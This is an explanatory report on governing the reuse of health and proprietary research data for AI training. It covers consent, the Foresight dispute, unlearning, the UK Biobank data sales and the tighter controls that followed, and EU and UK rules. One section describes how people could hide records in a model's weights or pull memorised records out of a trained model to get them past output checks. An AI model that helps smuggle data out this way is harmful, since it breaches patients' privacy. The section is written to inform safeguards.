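The case for broad reuse is strongest for rare conditions. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease affects about one person in a million each year, too few to train a separate model, but a foundation model can first learn from other people's recordings. Hanley and colleagues report that one such model, BrainWave, needed only five examples to learn to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease. Supporters can also argue that people who consent to unspecified research accept that they won't know the methods, and that researchers don't ask them again before using a new statistical technique. For collections made decades ago, researchers often can't ask for consent again, and the participants they can still find might not represent the rest.

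The benefits come from medical uses, so they can't justify workplace monitoring. A published general-purpose model is also more than a new technique, because it changes who can use the results and for what. If nobody can reach the participants, that is a reason for an independent committee to review the plan in their place.

Consent to future health research therefore probably covers training a model and using it for health research, but it is a poor basis for releasing the model to anyone for any purpose. Hanley and colleagues recommend controlled access whenever a model's capabilities or risks are uncertain. This would remove much of the disagreement, because a steward who controls the model can still hold its users to the terms participants agreed to.

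### The Foresight dispute

A similar dispute arose in England over the health records of nearly the entire population. Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a trusted research environment where approved users can analyse records without removing them.

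According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered about 57 million people from November 2018 to December 2023 and included over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses and medications. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the project, reports about 8 billion events from eight datasets and says the data were available only for Covid-19 research.

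The argument was about the slides' restriction. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each general practice legally controls its own patients' records. During the pandemic, NHS England's predecessor began collecting coded records from practices for Covid-19 purposes, and these records went into Foresight.

The project's supporters described its purpose in several ways. The case study mentions predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", but also lists expansion beyond Covid-related research as a goal. The British Heart Foundation, whose data science centre arranged access, said the model was restricted to Covid-related research and that the researchers were exploring how to widen its scope. The project's entry in the catalogue of HDR UK (Health Data Research UK), the charity that runs the centre, lists simulating clinical trials and supporting the government's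 aim of building "UK Sovereign foundation models" among its aims. The original purpose covers a model that predicts heart attacks in people who have had Covid-19, but it is much harder to argue that it covers one that predicts any illness in anyone.

The objection came from the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), which represent doctors. In Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), David Wrigley of the BMA said that GPs had not known the data was being used to train an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Kamila Hawthorne, who chairs the RCGP, said in a statement from the college (2025) that patients need to trust that no one uses their data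 "beyond what they've given permission for". NHS England agreed in June 2025 to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

NHS England replied that the researchers had worked under a data sharing agreement, which a GP advisory group had reviewed. Only approved researchers could enter the secure environment, and staff checked results before allowing them out. According to the slides, the model and its predictions also had to stay in that environment, and the technology companies supplying the computers could not access the data or the model. King's College London pointed to "rigorous approval processes" at the data science centre, which had involved members of the public.

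medConfidential, which campaigns on the confidentiality of medical records, complained to the ICO in July 2025. In *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), it points out that the GP advisory group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, before Foresight began in 2023. It found no mention of the model in the public minutes. If that is right, NHS England's reply was accurate about the agreement but did not answer the complaint about the model. The agreement covered many projects, and HDR UK's own board approved each one.

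The same complaint disputes that the data were anonymous. The environment replaced names and NHS numbers with a pseudonym but left medical events and their dates unchanged. The dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique to her, and anyone who knew them could find the rest of her history. medConfidential accepts that NHS England could legitimately disregard the national opt-out for pandemic research. If Foresight was not really pandemic research, that exception did not apply, and the data of people who had opted out should not have been included.

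NHS England also closed the separate approval route in June 2025 and sent the pending projects to its independent data advisory group. According to medConfidential, the group did not support most of them at first. This is fairly strong evidence that HDR UK's board had been applying a lower standard, but it is not direct evidence about Foresight, which never went to the group for approval.

The official findings are still not public. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests, records that the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025) note a verbal update to the advisory group in August 2025 under "confidential advice", but don't give its content. The main account of the outcome is in *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, a group openly hostile to the project. It reports that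 the ICO regarded NHS England, not HDR UK, as legally responsible for the data, and accepted that Foresight was a Covid project.

The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. According to the passages medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, before NHS England stopped their access. They had also measured how well it predicted Covid-19 outcomes, but had not yet asked to export any results. So there is no sign that patient data leaked, and no checked result supports the case study's statement that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". The project was still paused when medConfidential wrote about the preprint.

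medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) proposes that developers test models inside the secure environment and take out only their findings, such as which patients benefit from a drug. This would protect privacy better than releasing a large model that may contain traces of records, but it would also prevent hospitals from using the model to help individual patients, which was one of the reasons for building it.

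According to medConfidential, a new legal direction in 2026 authorised wider reuse of the pandemic GP data. A future project might therefore have a legal basis that Foresight lacked, but patients would have had no more say in it.

### What withdrawal can achieve

Withdrawing consent is most effective before training starts. The steward deletes the record or blocks it from new releases, and developers delete their copies. This works only if the steward can still tell which record belongs to the person. A hospital that destroys the key linking random numbers to patients protects their privacy but can no longer honour a withdrawal.

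If a participant withdraws consent after a model has been trained on their data, the developer can often delete the record and lawfully keep the model. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, and people cannot demand erasure if it would seriously impair the research. US federal guidance lets researchers keep and analyse data they collected before a participant withdrew.

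Regulators can go further if the training itself was improper. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, said in December 2024 that authorities may order the erasure of a model trained on unlawfully processed data. Because these remedies remove the entire model, regulators are unlikely to use them when a single patient withdraws consent.

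Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular records without discarding the model. Only retraining without those records is certain to do this. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation needed by splitting the data into separate shards, training one small model on each, and combining the models' answers. When someone withdraws consent, the developer retrains only the model that used the shard containing that person's data.

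With 20 shards, one withdrawal means retraining on 5 per cent of the data. But the saving shrinks as withdrawals accumulate. If *k* people withdraw at random from *S* shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is:

```
1 − (1 − 1/S)^k
```

For 20 shards and 30 withdrawals, that is about 79 per cent. Each small model is also trained on only a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate, especially on rare diseases. The method doesn't suit large models like Foresight, which are useful because a single model is trained on everyone's data.

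For such models, developers mostly use approximate methods, which adjust the weights until the model performs badly on the unwanted records and about as well as before on the rest. It is hard to establish whether the information is gone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods on language models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. With methods designed to preserve general ability, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. This rose to 83 per cent when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine step to save memory. Their tests used text rather than patient records, and later methods may do better, but a hospital would be unwise to promise patients that unlearning works.

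It is difficult to prove that a developer has removed a record's influence from a trained model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with and without a given record can lead to the same weights. An outsider therefore cannot confirm the removal by inspecting the weights alone and needs documentation of how the developer carried it out.

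Developers can also limit each person's influence from the start. Differential privacy, a training method that adds calibrated random noise, guarantees that including or excluding one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a set factor. If that factor is 1.1, a withdrawal would make little difference. More noise strengthens the guarantee but lowers accuracy, and the loss tends to be greatest for patients with unusual conditions.

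A consent form should give a date after which withdrawing consent will stop new uses of the data but will not affect models already trained on it.

### Claims by groups

Individual consent doesn't cover harm to a group. In the 1990s members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University, believing it was for diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and some results contradicted its traditional account of those origins. The consent form referred broadly to "behavioral/medical disorders", so a program that matches proposed uses to consent terms might have approved some of this work. The university settled with the tribe in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples.

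Cases like this led to the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) presents them as a complement to the FAIR principles, which make data easier to share but leave out differences in power and history. For AI training, authority to control is the most demanding of the four. It means that an Indigenous people can decide how others use data about it, even if each person has signed a consent form and names have been removed.

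Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of Māori speech from its community, trained its own speech recognition models on them, and wrote a licence intended to keep the benefits with Māori. It was in a strong position to do so because it held the recordings. A people whose data are already in public archives has to persuade each steward separately.

Proposals for a "social licence", meaning public acceptance of a practice as distinct from legal permission, apply similar ideas to other communities. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, used the concept to explain the failure of care.data, an earlier NHS plan to collect GP records, which had legal authority but lost public support.

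The GovLab's *Reimagining Data Governance for AI* (2025), written with the French development agency AFD, proposes a procedure in which a community works out which uses of its data it accepts, records those preferences, and has them enforced. It provides a questionnaire for the first step and sample contract clauses for the second. For enforcement, it suggests options ranging from contracts and national regulation to data trusts, in which an intermediary manages data on the community's behalf. The procedure is meant mainly for low- and middle-income countries, where people often have little say over data that foreign companies use.

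The main objection is that communities are hard to represent. The Havasupai have an elected council, although members of the tribe may disagree with it. Epilepsy patients have no council, and those who answer questionnaires or attend meetings are likely to have more time and stronger opinions than the rest. In the Foresight dispute, the data science centre's public contributors had helped to approve a project that the doctors' committee and medConfidential wanted stopped. The committee spoke about patients' trust and medConfidential campaigned in patients' name, but no one had asked the 57 million patients themselves.

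Supporters of social licensing can reply that research ethics already relies on imperfect representatives, since a few lay committee members decide for thousands of participants. The realistic alternative is often a decision by the sponsors and investigators alone, as Clayton and colleagues found in biomedical repositories. But a community that gains a say needs a way to enforce it, and the GovLab's proposal is least developed on enforcement because its report concentrates on the first two steps.

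## Controlled access and what happens after approval

Consent terms, licences and a community's wishes have little effect unless the data steward can hold users to them. For sensitive data, stewards usually rely on controlled access and have tended to focus on deciding whom to approve, but the breach at UK Biobank happened after approval.

### From application to deletion

UK Biobank recruited its 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They agreed that researchers anywhere in the world, in universities or companies, could use their data for health research in the public interest. In the June 2026 report of its Oversight Committee, UK Biobank (2026) describes a procedure with most of the usual stages of controlled access:

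1. Application. The institution has to show a record of health research, and staff run it and its researchers through sanctions checks. The researchers describe their project and the data they want.
2. Committee review. The Access Committee decides whether the project is health research in the public interest. It can refer difficult cases to an ethics committee or a panel of participants.
3. Data use agreement. The institution signs the Material Transfer Agreement, which is not negotiable. The agreement normally lasts three years, limits use to the approved project, and forbids selling the data or passing them on.
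4. Analysis. Registered researchers work on the data, and the institution reports to UK Biobank every year.
5. Output check. Someone inspects the files that researchers want to take away. UK Biobank did not have this stage.
6. Deletion. When the project ends, the institution deletes any copies it holds and confirms that it has done so.

Other stewards usually call the deciding body a data access committee. Its members compare the plan with the participants' consent and judge whether the applicants can handle the data properly. At the NIH, government staff sit on these committees, and researchers must renew their approval every year.

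An access committee can judge only the plan it receives. In 2016–17 UK Biobank began to accept exploratory projects, which get a broad set of data without a fixed research question. This approach suits machine learning, because researchers often don't know in advance which variables will matter, but it makes it harder to say later that a use fell outside the project.

UK Biobank compares publications with the approved plan, and their authors with the list of registered researchers. Every year the researchers' institution also declares that it is complying with the agreement. These checks rely on what the institution publishes or declares, so they would probably miss a copy of the data that someone passed on quietly.

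### The Five Safes and trusted research environments

Many stewards organise their controls around the Five Safes, a framework that the UK Office for National Statistics began in 2003 with four.

| Principle | Question for the steward | Practice at UK Biobank before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data | Could the records identify someone? | Staff removed names, NHS numbers and rare occupations, and blurred the faces in brain scans |
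| Safe projects | Is the purpose acceptable? | The Access Committee approved each project |
| Safe people | Are the users trustworthy? | Staff vetted each registered researcher |
| Safe settings | Can data escape from the place where people use them? | A contract required secure storage; from 2024 most users had to work on an online platform |
| Safe outputs | Do the results contain individual records? | Staff reviewed publications, but not the files leaving the platform |

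The last row was the weak point because a steward who reviews a publication sees only what the researchers chose to print, and by then the underlying files may have been on the researchers' own computers for months.

A trusted research environment, such as the one in which researchers trained Foresight, is meant to secure both the setting and the outputs. An output check, or airlock, controls what leaves. Our Future Health, another large British health study, describes its airlock in *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*. HDR UK's *TRE Green Paper* made the case for moving health research to trusted research environments, with requirements based on the Five Safes. UK government policy applies the same approach to research on NHS data under the name "secure data environment".

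Checking outputs takes some skill because a hidden figure can sometimes be worked out from the others. Suppose a researcher wants to export a table showing that 112 people in a region have a rare liver disease, of whom 108 are men. The environment doesn't allow counts below five, so the researcher hides the number of women, but anyone can subtract 108 from 112 to get 4. UK Biobank advises researchers to round counts before adding them up. Rounding to the nearest five gives 110 men, 5 women and a total of 115, from which nobody can recover the true numbers.

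UK Biobank estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and decided to automate the work instead. It published an early notice to possible suppliers, *Airlock Software for Research Analysis Platform* (2025), in April 2025, but did not start formal procurement until February 2026.

### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its participants' data was for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the study, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that were already public, but three seemed to offer records of individual participants.

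One of the three listings advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Staff traced its sample screenshots to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. Tongji Hospital gave a similar explanation for another listing, saying that a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account.

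The remaining listing is still unexplained. Its screenshot showed participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But the dataset the seller supplied matched a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.

The platform should have prevented this. Since August 2024 it had blocked downloads of the files that UK Biobank supplied, but researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they need their results to publish. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the participants' records before exporting them, so that the platform treated the files as results. UK Biobank's policy prohibited this, but there was no technical check for it.

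Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) quotes a minister telling the House of Commons on 23 April that this was "a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation. The institutions were accredited, but in two of the three cases the person who exported the data was not registered to use it, and all the exports breached the agreement. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants that month that three institutions had had their access suspended, and by June UK Biobank had banned four.

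The report's account depends heavily on what the hospitals told UK Biobank, which had little opportunity to verify it. An outside contractor obtained five datasets connected with the listings. Four were public summary statistics, and the fifth contained participants' records from Tongji Hospital's project. UK Biobank believes no one bought any of the data. It had only just begun to review the platform's logs, which go back to mid-2024 and may be incomplete, so there could have been other exports.

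BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) describes the Oversight Committee as independent. However, UK Biobank states that three of the committee's members were trustees of the charity, one of whom chairs the Access Committee. The Oversight Committee's secretary was the charity's general counsel, whom the committee also interviewed. The committee did appoint an independent risk expert, whose main finding was that UK Biobank might never have known about the sales without the tip, because its own monitoring had not picked up the listings.

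The full board heard about the breach a week after the tip, and participants learned of it from the news or UK Biobank's website two days later. By 22 May, UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals among the roughly 425,000 participants it could still contact, or about one in 2,700. That rate is low, but withdrawing does not affect copies of the data that have already left UK Biobank.

It is hard to say how much harm the listings could do. The records had no names or addresses, and UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without the participant's cooperation. But the Oversight Committee accepted that a determined person could identify someone by combining the records with other public information, and called for better evidence on how likely that is.

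### Copies that had already left

Output checks cannot recover data that researchers have already downloaded. When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, they downloaded the data and worked on their own computers, as was normal then. More than 4,000 projects had received copies by mid-2024.

According to the Oversight Committee, about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the policy change. About 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies after their agreements ended. About 200 have exemptions, mostly until the end of 2026, in part because the platform lacked tools for analysing medical images. The report does not make clear how far these groups overlap.

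An institution that has not confirmed deletion may still have deleted the data, since the researcher responsible may have removed the files and then moved to another job. A confirmation is a statement by the institution, which UK Biobank has not independently checked. The agreement gives UK Biobank the right to audit deletion, and the committee wants it to use that right where the risk is highest.

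Downloaded copies have also leaked by accident, most often through GitHub, a site where people share computer code. Many journals require researchers to publish the code behind an article, and a researcher who uploads the whole project folder may include a table of participants. Deleting the table afterwards is not enough, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project and someone may already have copied the table. UK Biobank also pursues cases on similar sites, including Zenodo and the Chinese service Gitee.

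Critics had raised these problems before the breach. In March 2026 medConfidential (2026) wrote that UK Biobank had lost control of its dataset and had resorted to sending legal takedown requests to hosting companies. In *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), the group added that the platform was running "seemingly without output checking". The Oversight Committee later confirmed this.

### Nine recommendations and a slow reopening

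The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted all of them:

1. Tell a standing committee of the board about any incident within 24 hours.
2. Be able to write to every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of systems and data.
4. Review how researchers get access, and consider tougher sanctions.
5. Set up a security team that looks for misuse and exposed data.
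6. Remove the copies that researchers have downloaded, and audit the results.
7. Stop all downloads of participants' records from the platform.
8. Commission research, with other studies, on the risk of re-identification.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

The seventh recommendation would have done the most to prevent the Xianyu exports, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also considers it the most important change. Stricter vetting of applicants would have made little difference in the two cases that the hospitals explained, because the people who took the data had never applied for access. The platform already uses multi-factor authentication, but a registered user can still help a colleague log in.

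UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. At first it planned only to limit the size of exported files and monitor them daily. A size limit alone would have been a weak safeguard, since ten coded values for each of 500,000 people, at two bytes per value, take up only 10 megabytes. UK Biobank later decided to keep the platform closed until it had an output check.

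In a later notice, *UKB-RAP*, Rory Collins (2026) announced a phased return from September and extended every project by six months. Researchers would at first be able to analyse data but not export their results. A manual output check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that outside experts and the bodies that supply health records must first be satisfied with the platform's security. Institutions must also have completed their training, annual reports and deletions, which gives those that ignored earlier reminders a strong reason to reply.

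The reopening did not happen in September. On 13 November Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported, based on a statement Collins made on 22 October, that an independent security firm had approved the platform but UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the health data bodies. UK Biobank was not accepting applications for new projects, and according to *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) it does not expect to add new data until the first half of 2027. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a session on 16 December about the staged reopening and what researchers will be able to take off the platform.

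### Model weights as a way out

A person checking outputs can spot a count that is too small in a table of averages, but a trained model may consist of millions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they contain someone's medical history. The Oversight Committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records, and it wants a faster review of the risk.

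Some models contain training records by design. A k-nearest-neighbours model classifies a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to store all their records, and exporting the model also exports the dataset.

A neural network stores no records as such, but it often has enough room for them. Suppose a team trains a network with 100 million weights, at four bytes each, on 200 coded values for each of 500,000 people, at two bytes each:

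```
weights: 100,000,000 × 4 bytes = 400 megabytes
records: 500,000 × 200 × 2 bytes = 200 megabytes
```

The weights take up twice as much space as the whole table. Normal training does not fill that space with copies of the data, but a dishonest user could try to. In 2017 Congzheng Song and colleagues at Cornell University showed that someone who controls the training code can hide training data in a model's weights with little loss of accuracy. The risk is realistic on a platform where users have already disguised records as results.

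The evidence on accidental copying varies with the kind of model and data. In 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues inserted invented patient names into hospital notes from MIMIC and trained BERT language models on them. Their simple methods mostly failed to get the models to link the names to medical conditions. Copying has been a bigger problem in image generators. Salman Ul Hassan Dar and colleagues, in Heidelberg, trained diffusion models, which produce new images, on X-rays, CT and MRI scans. The models had memorised more than a third of the training images, and more than two thirds of the synthetic images they produced were copies of real patients' scans. Larger training sets reduced the problem, but datasets on rare diseases are often small.

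Models of whole medical histories are closer to what UK Biobank's users build. In 2025 Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues tested how much such a model reveals to an attacker who already knows part of a patient's record. The more the attacker knew, the more the model revealed. An attacker who needs a dozen dated test results to learn one more fact poses little threat, because anyone with that much information probably has the record already. The risk is higher for patients with unusual conditions, for whom a few details may be enough.

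In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could tell from a study's published summary statistics alone whether that person had taken part. The NIH moved such statistics behind controlled access, then relaxed the rule for most studies ten years later. Generative models can create a similar risk. Bristena Oprisanu and colleagues (2022) compared six ways of generating artificial genomes and found that none reliably combined useful data with strong privacy. Even when the artificial genomes looked realistic overall, an attacker could often tell that particular people had been in the training data.

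Under a 2025 NIH notice, researchers who train a generative model on the agency's controlled-access genomic data may not share the model or its weights with anyone outside the approved project, or keep the model after the project closes. They also may not put the data into public AI tools. The rule is simple to apply because nobody has to prove that a particular model leaks data. But it also covers models that have memorised nothing, and other scientists who want to check a result have to apply for the data and train the model again.

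Other stewards allow more, as PhysioNet does for models derived from MIMIC. Some British secure environments have worked on testing models before release by attacking them as an outsider would and measuring what information leaks. This is better than visual inspection, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to later attacks, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. For a model trained on identifiable patient records, the safer default is to keep the weights inside the environment and release them only after such tests and only if the data access committee approves.

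### New rules in Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Health Data Space, an EU law that entered into force in March 2025, will make controlled access the standard route to health records for research in all member states. The main rules on reuse are due to apply from March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genomic and clinical trial data, from March 2031.

Each country will have at least one health data access body. Researchers and companies will apply to it for a permit, and it will normally have three months to decide on a complete application. Permits can last up to ten years. The law lists the permitted purposes, which include training and testing AI systems for health care. It also bans some uses, such as advertising and harmful decisions about people's insurance or job offers.

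Hospitals and other holders will have to supply the data once the access body grants a permit. Users will normally receive anonymous data, and can get coded records of individuals only if they explain why they need them. They will work in a secure environment, from which they may download only non-personal data. The access body has to review what they want to download, so every country will need this check, which UK Biobank lacked. The access body can also bar users who break the rules from access for up to five years.

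It is less clear how this will work for models. In December 2024 the EU's data protection regulators said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it. Access bodies will therefore have to judge each trained model with the imperfect tests available, or keep it inside the secure environment.

People will be able to opt out of the reuse of their records without giving a reason, and to change their minds later. An opt-out will not affect permits that an access body has already granted, and countries may allow exceptions for certain public-interest research. Under a ten-year permit, a person who opts out in the first year could therefore remain in a research dataset for nine more years.

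Three months after the UK Biobank breach came to light, the UK government published new guidance for government-funded holders of human genomic data. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), issued on 2 July, sets out how they should decide who gets access, which security requirements apply, and what they should consider when people apply from abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) summarises the approach as secure data environments, controls on international access and protective measures based on the Five Safes.

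International access is the most contentious part of controlled access. All the institutions linked to the Xianyu listings were in China, so a ban on Chinese institutions would have prevented those exports. The NIH imposed such a ban in April 2025, when it closed its controlled-access repositories to institutions in China and five other countries. But UK Biobank's participants agreed to sharing on equal terms with researchers worldwide, and the person who reported the listings was probably in China too. A country ban also doesn't prevent researchers in Britain or the United States from carelessly uploading data to GitHub.

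### The costs of tighter control

Open access to UK Biobank has produced a great deal of research. UKRI's *World’s largest genetic project unveils incredible new data* reports more than 30,000 registered researchers from over 90 countries and more than 9,000 peer-reviewed papers. The platform's closure cut off analyses that were still running. Researchers wrote to UK Biobank that they could no longer finish theses, conference submissions and funded projects on time.

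The sudden closure caused a large part of this cost, and the manual check that UK Biobank had considered too labour-intensive might have prevented it. If each of the 80 checkers cost £50,000 a year (an illustrative assumption), together they would cost £4 million a year, or about £140 for each of the 28,582 researchers. A manual check also causes delays, because someone who wants one more graph before a deadline has to wait for approval. But stewards can reduce the delay by letting software approve small summary tables and sending only large files and models to a person.

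For poorer institutions, the problem is cost. A university used to be able to download the data and analyse them on computers it already owned, but on a cloud platform it pays for computing and storage as long as the project lasts. The UK government's *Human Genome Databases* describes every form of computing on this scale as costly, and says nobody has settled how to make secure environments both financially sustainable and affordable for researchers. Complying with the rules for downloaded data is also becoming more expensive. Since January 2025 the NIH has asked users of controlled-access genomic data to attest that their systems meet a federal security standard, which is harder for a small college to meet than for a large medical school.

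Sanctions can also fall on people who did nothing wrong. Under its *Data security and you*, Genomics England can ban an entire institution if one user deliberately breaches security, and UK Biobank has done the same to four hospitals. This gives institutions a reason to supervise their staff, but a doctoral student in another department may lose access to their thesis data because of a stranger's actions.

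Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that oversight should continue after access begins, in proportion to the risk, and that technical safeguards such as audit logs are not enough unless an institution is accountable for what happens to the data. The UK Biobank case supports this argument but also shows that the kind of oversight matters. UK Biobank already had continuing oversight on paper, through annual reports and compliance declarations, but these gave no warning. Inspecting files before they leave, reviewing logs while an export is still recent, and verifying deletions would have helped, because these checks do not depend on users' honesty.

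Secure platforms can also widen access, because a researcher without a powerful computer can rent one by the hour. Whether that happens depends on who pays. Wellcome, a British research charity, has given UK Biobank money for computing credits and the automated output check. Stewards who move their data onto a platform should budget for both, or the new safeguards will mainly exclude the groups with the least money.

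## Reusing companies' proprietary research data

Most companies keep their research data to themselves. These data may include a drug company's test results for hundreds of thousands of compounds or a steelmaker's decades of furnace logs. A model trained on several firms' records would often outperform one trained on a single firm's, but each contributing firm would also be helping its competitors.

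### Why companies hold data back

Rivals could use a company's unpublished list of compounds to work out which diseases and chemical families it is working on. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, companies are often unwilling to share data even on compounds that failed. Rivals could use those data to avoid the same failures. But when companies withhold them, models trained on public data have few failures to learn from.

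Patents give companies another reason to delay sharing data. An invention must be new when the company applies for a patent, and in Europe almost any earlier publication counts against it, including the company's own. US law lets inventors apply up to a year after they first disclose an invention. Releasing a chemical structure in a public training set before applying could prevent a company from patenting it.

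Firms share safety data more readily, since they all benefit from knowing which kinds of molecule are toxic. According to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, firms in the European project eTRANSAFE shared information from more than 10,000 studies and then explored sharing raw toxicity results to train models.

Manufacturers' confidential data often includes other people's private information. *Large Models for Battery Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) describes carmakers that could jointly train a model of how batteries age but want to protect their cell chemistry and their customers' driving patterns. Charging station operators also hold useful data but don't want competitors to see how busy each station is.

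### When the holder cannot say who owns a record

A company willing to share its data may still not know whether it is free to do so. Suppose a drug company's database records that compound 4471 blocks an enzyme at 40 nanomolar, and a data scientist wants to train a model on that result. Nobody has copyright in a bare measurement, so whether the company can share it depends on what the parties involved have promised each other.

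| Who was involved | What they did | What their contract may restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A biotech partner | Designed the compound in a joint project | Use of the results outside that project |
| A university | Supplied the cells for the test | Commercial use of anything learned from them |
| A contract laboratory | Ran the test | Disclosure of its test method |
| A firm the company later bought | Paid for the work in 2009 | Transfer of the partner's data to a new owner |

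A company's database probably records only the compound, the enzyme and the measured value, not the contracts that apply to each result. Lawyers can read four contracts for one result, but not for each of 400,000. If every record has a project code that links to its contract, the company can sort the records in bulk. Without such codes, the cautious choice is to leave out every doubtful record, which removes mostly older and collaborative work and skews what the model learns.

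A workshop that machines turbine blades has a similar problem. It holds the engine maker's drawings under a confidentiality clause, buys an alloy whose recipe the supplier keeps secret, and runs a milling machine that sends vibration readings to the machine's builder. A model that predicts faulty blades might need the drawings, the recipe and the readings.

### How careless reuse can destroy a trade secret

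A trade secret is information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. EU and US law use nearly the same three conditions. The holder doesn't have to register it, and it can last indefinitely. But it gives no protection against a rival who makes the same discovery independently, or who learns it by taking apart a product bought legally.

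Under the third condition, a company can lose the right through its own behaviour. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a company loses its property right in a trade secret if it discloses the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Courts look at what the company did before the leak, such as whether it limited access and made recipients sign confidentiality agreements, but they don't expect perfect security. Copying secret test results into an open project folder could therefore expose them and give a thief's lawyers evidence that the company never protected them.

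AI tools make it easy to disclose confidential data by mistake. In 2023 Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company then banned generative AI tools on its devices. Uploaded data can still be a trade secret. If the provider has agreed to keep the files confidential and not to train on them, the upload resembles sending samples to an outside laboratory. Uploading through a personal account whose terms let the provider reuse the material would be much harder to defend.

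The FAIR principles recommend publishing rich metadata even for closed data, but a title such as "Inhibitors of enzyme Y, 2019–2026" could reveal a company's research programme. The company can instead publish a vaguer description and keep the full one internal.

### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, limits companies' freedom to withhold data from connected products. These are devices, such as cars, wind turbines and factory machines, that collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit it. The product's user, meaning whoever owns, rents or leases it, can demand the data from the company that holds it, usually the manufacturer, or have the company send it to someone else.

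The workshop could have its milling machine's vibration readings sent to a start-up that trains models to predict breakdowns. The right covers raw and lightly processed data but not conclusions the manufacturer has drawn from them with its own complex algorithms, such as a wear score. The start-up may use the readings only for purposes it has agreed with the workshop. It may not use them to develop a competing milling machine, but it may offer a competing repair service.

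Under the Data Act, a manufacturer also needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal data from the machine, including to train its own models. To train on data from all 3,000 machines it has sold, it needs a clause permitting this in 3,000 contracts. The Act also states that the EU's database right does not cover data from connected products, so a manufacturer cannot use that right to block a user's request for the data.

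The manufacturer first has to identify which data are trade secrets, and can then require safeguards such as confidentiality agreements and strict access rules. If the two sides can't agree, or the user breaks the agreement, the manufacturer may withhold the data or stop sharing them. It may refuse outright only in exceptional cases, when it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the safeguards. It has to give its reasons in writing and notify the national authority, and the user can challenge the decision.

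Manufacturers worry that this test comes too late, because damage from a leak is hard to demonstrate in advance. Users worry that a manufacturer will call everything a secret and leave a small workshop to dispute it. The duty to notify the authority helps with the second worry, since it creates a record when a company refuses every request.

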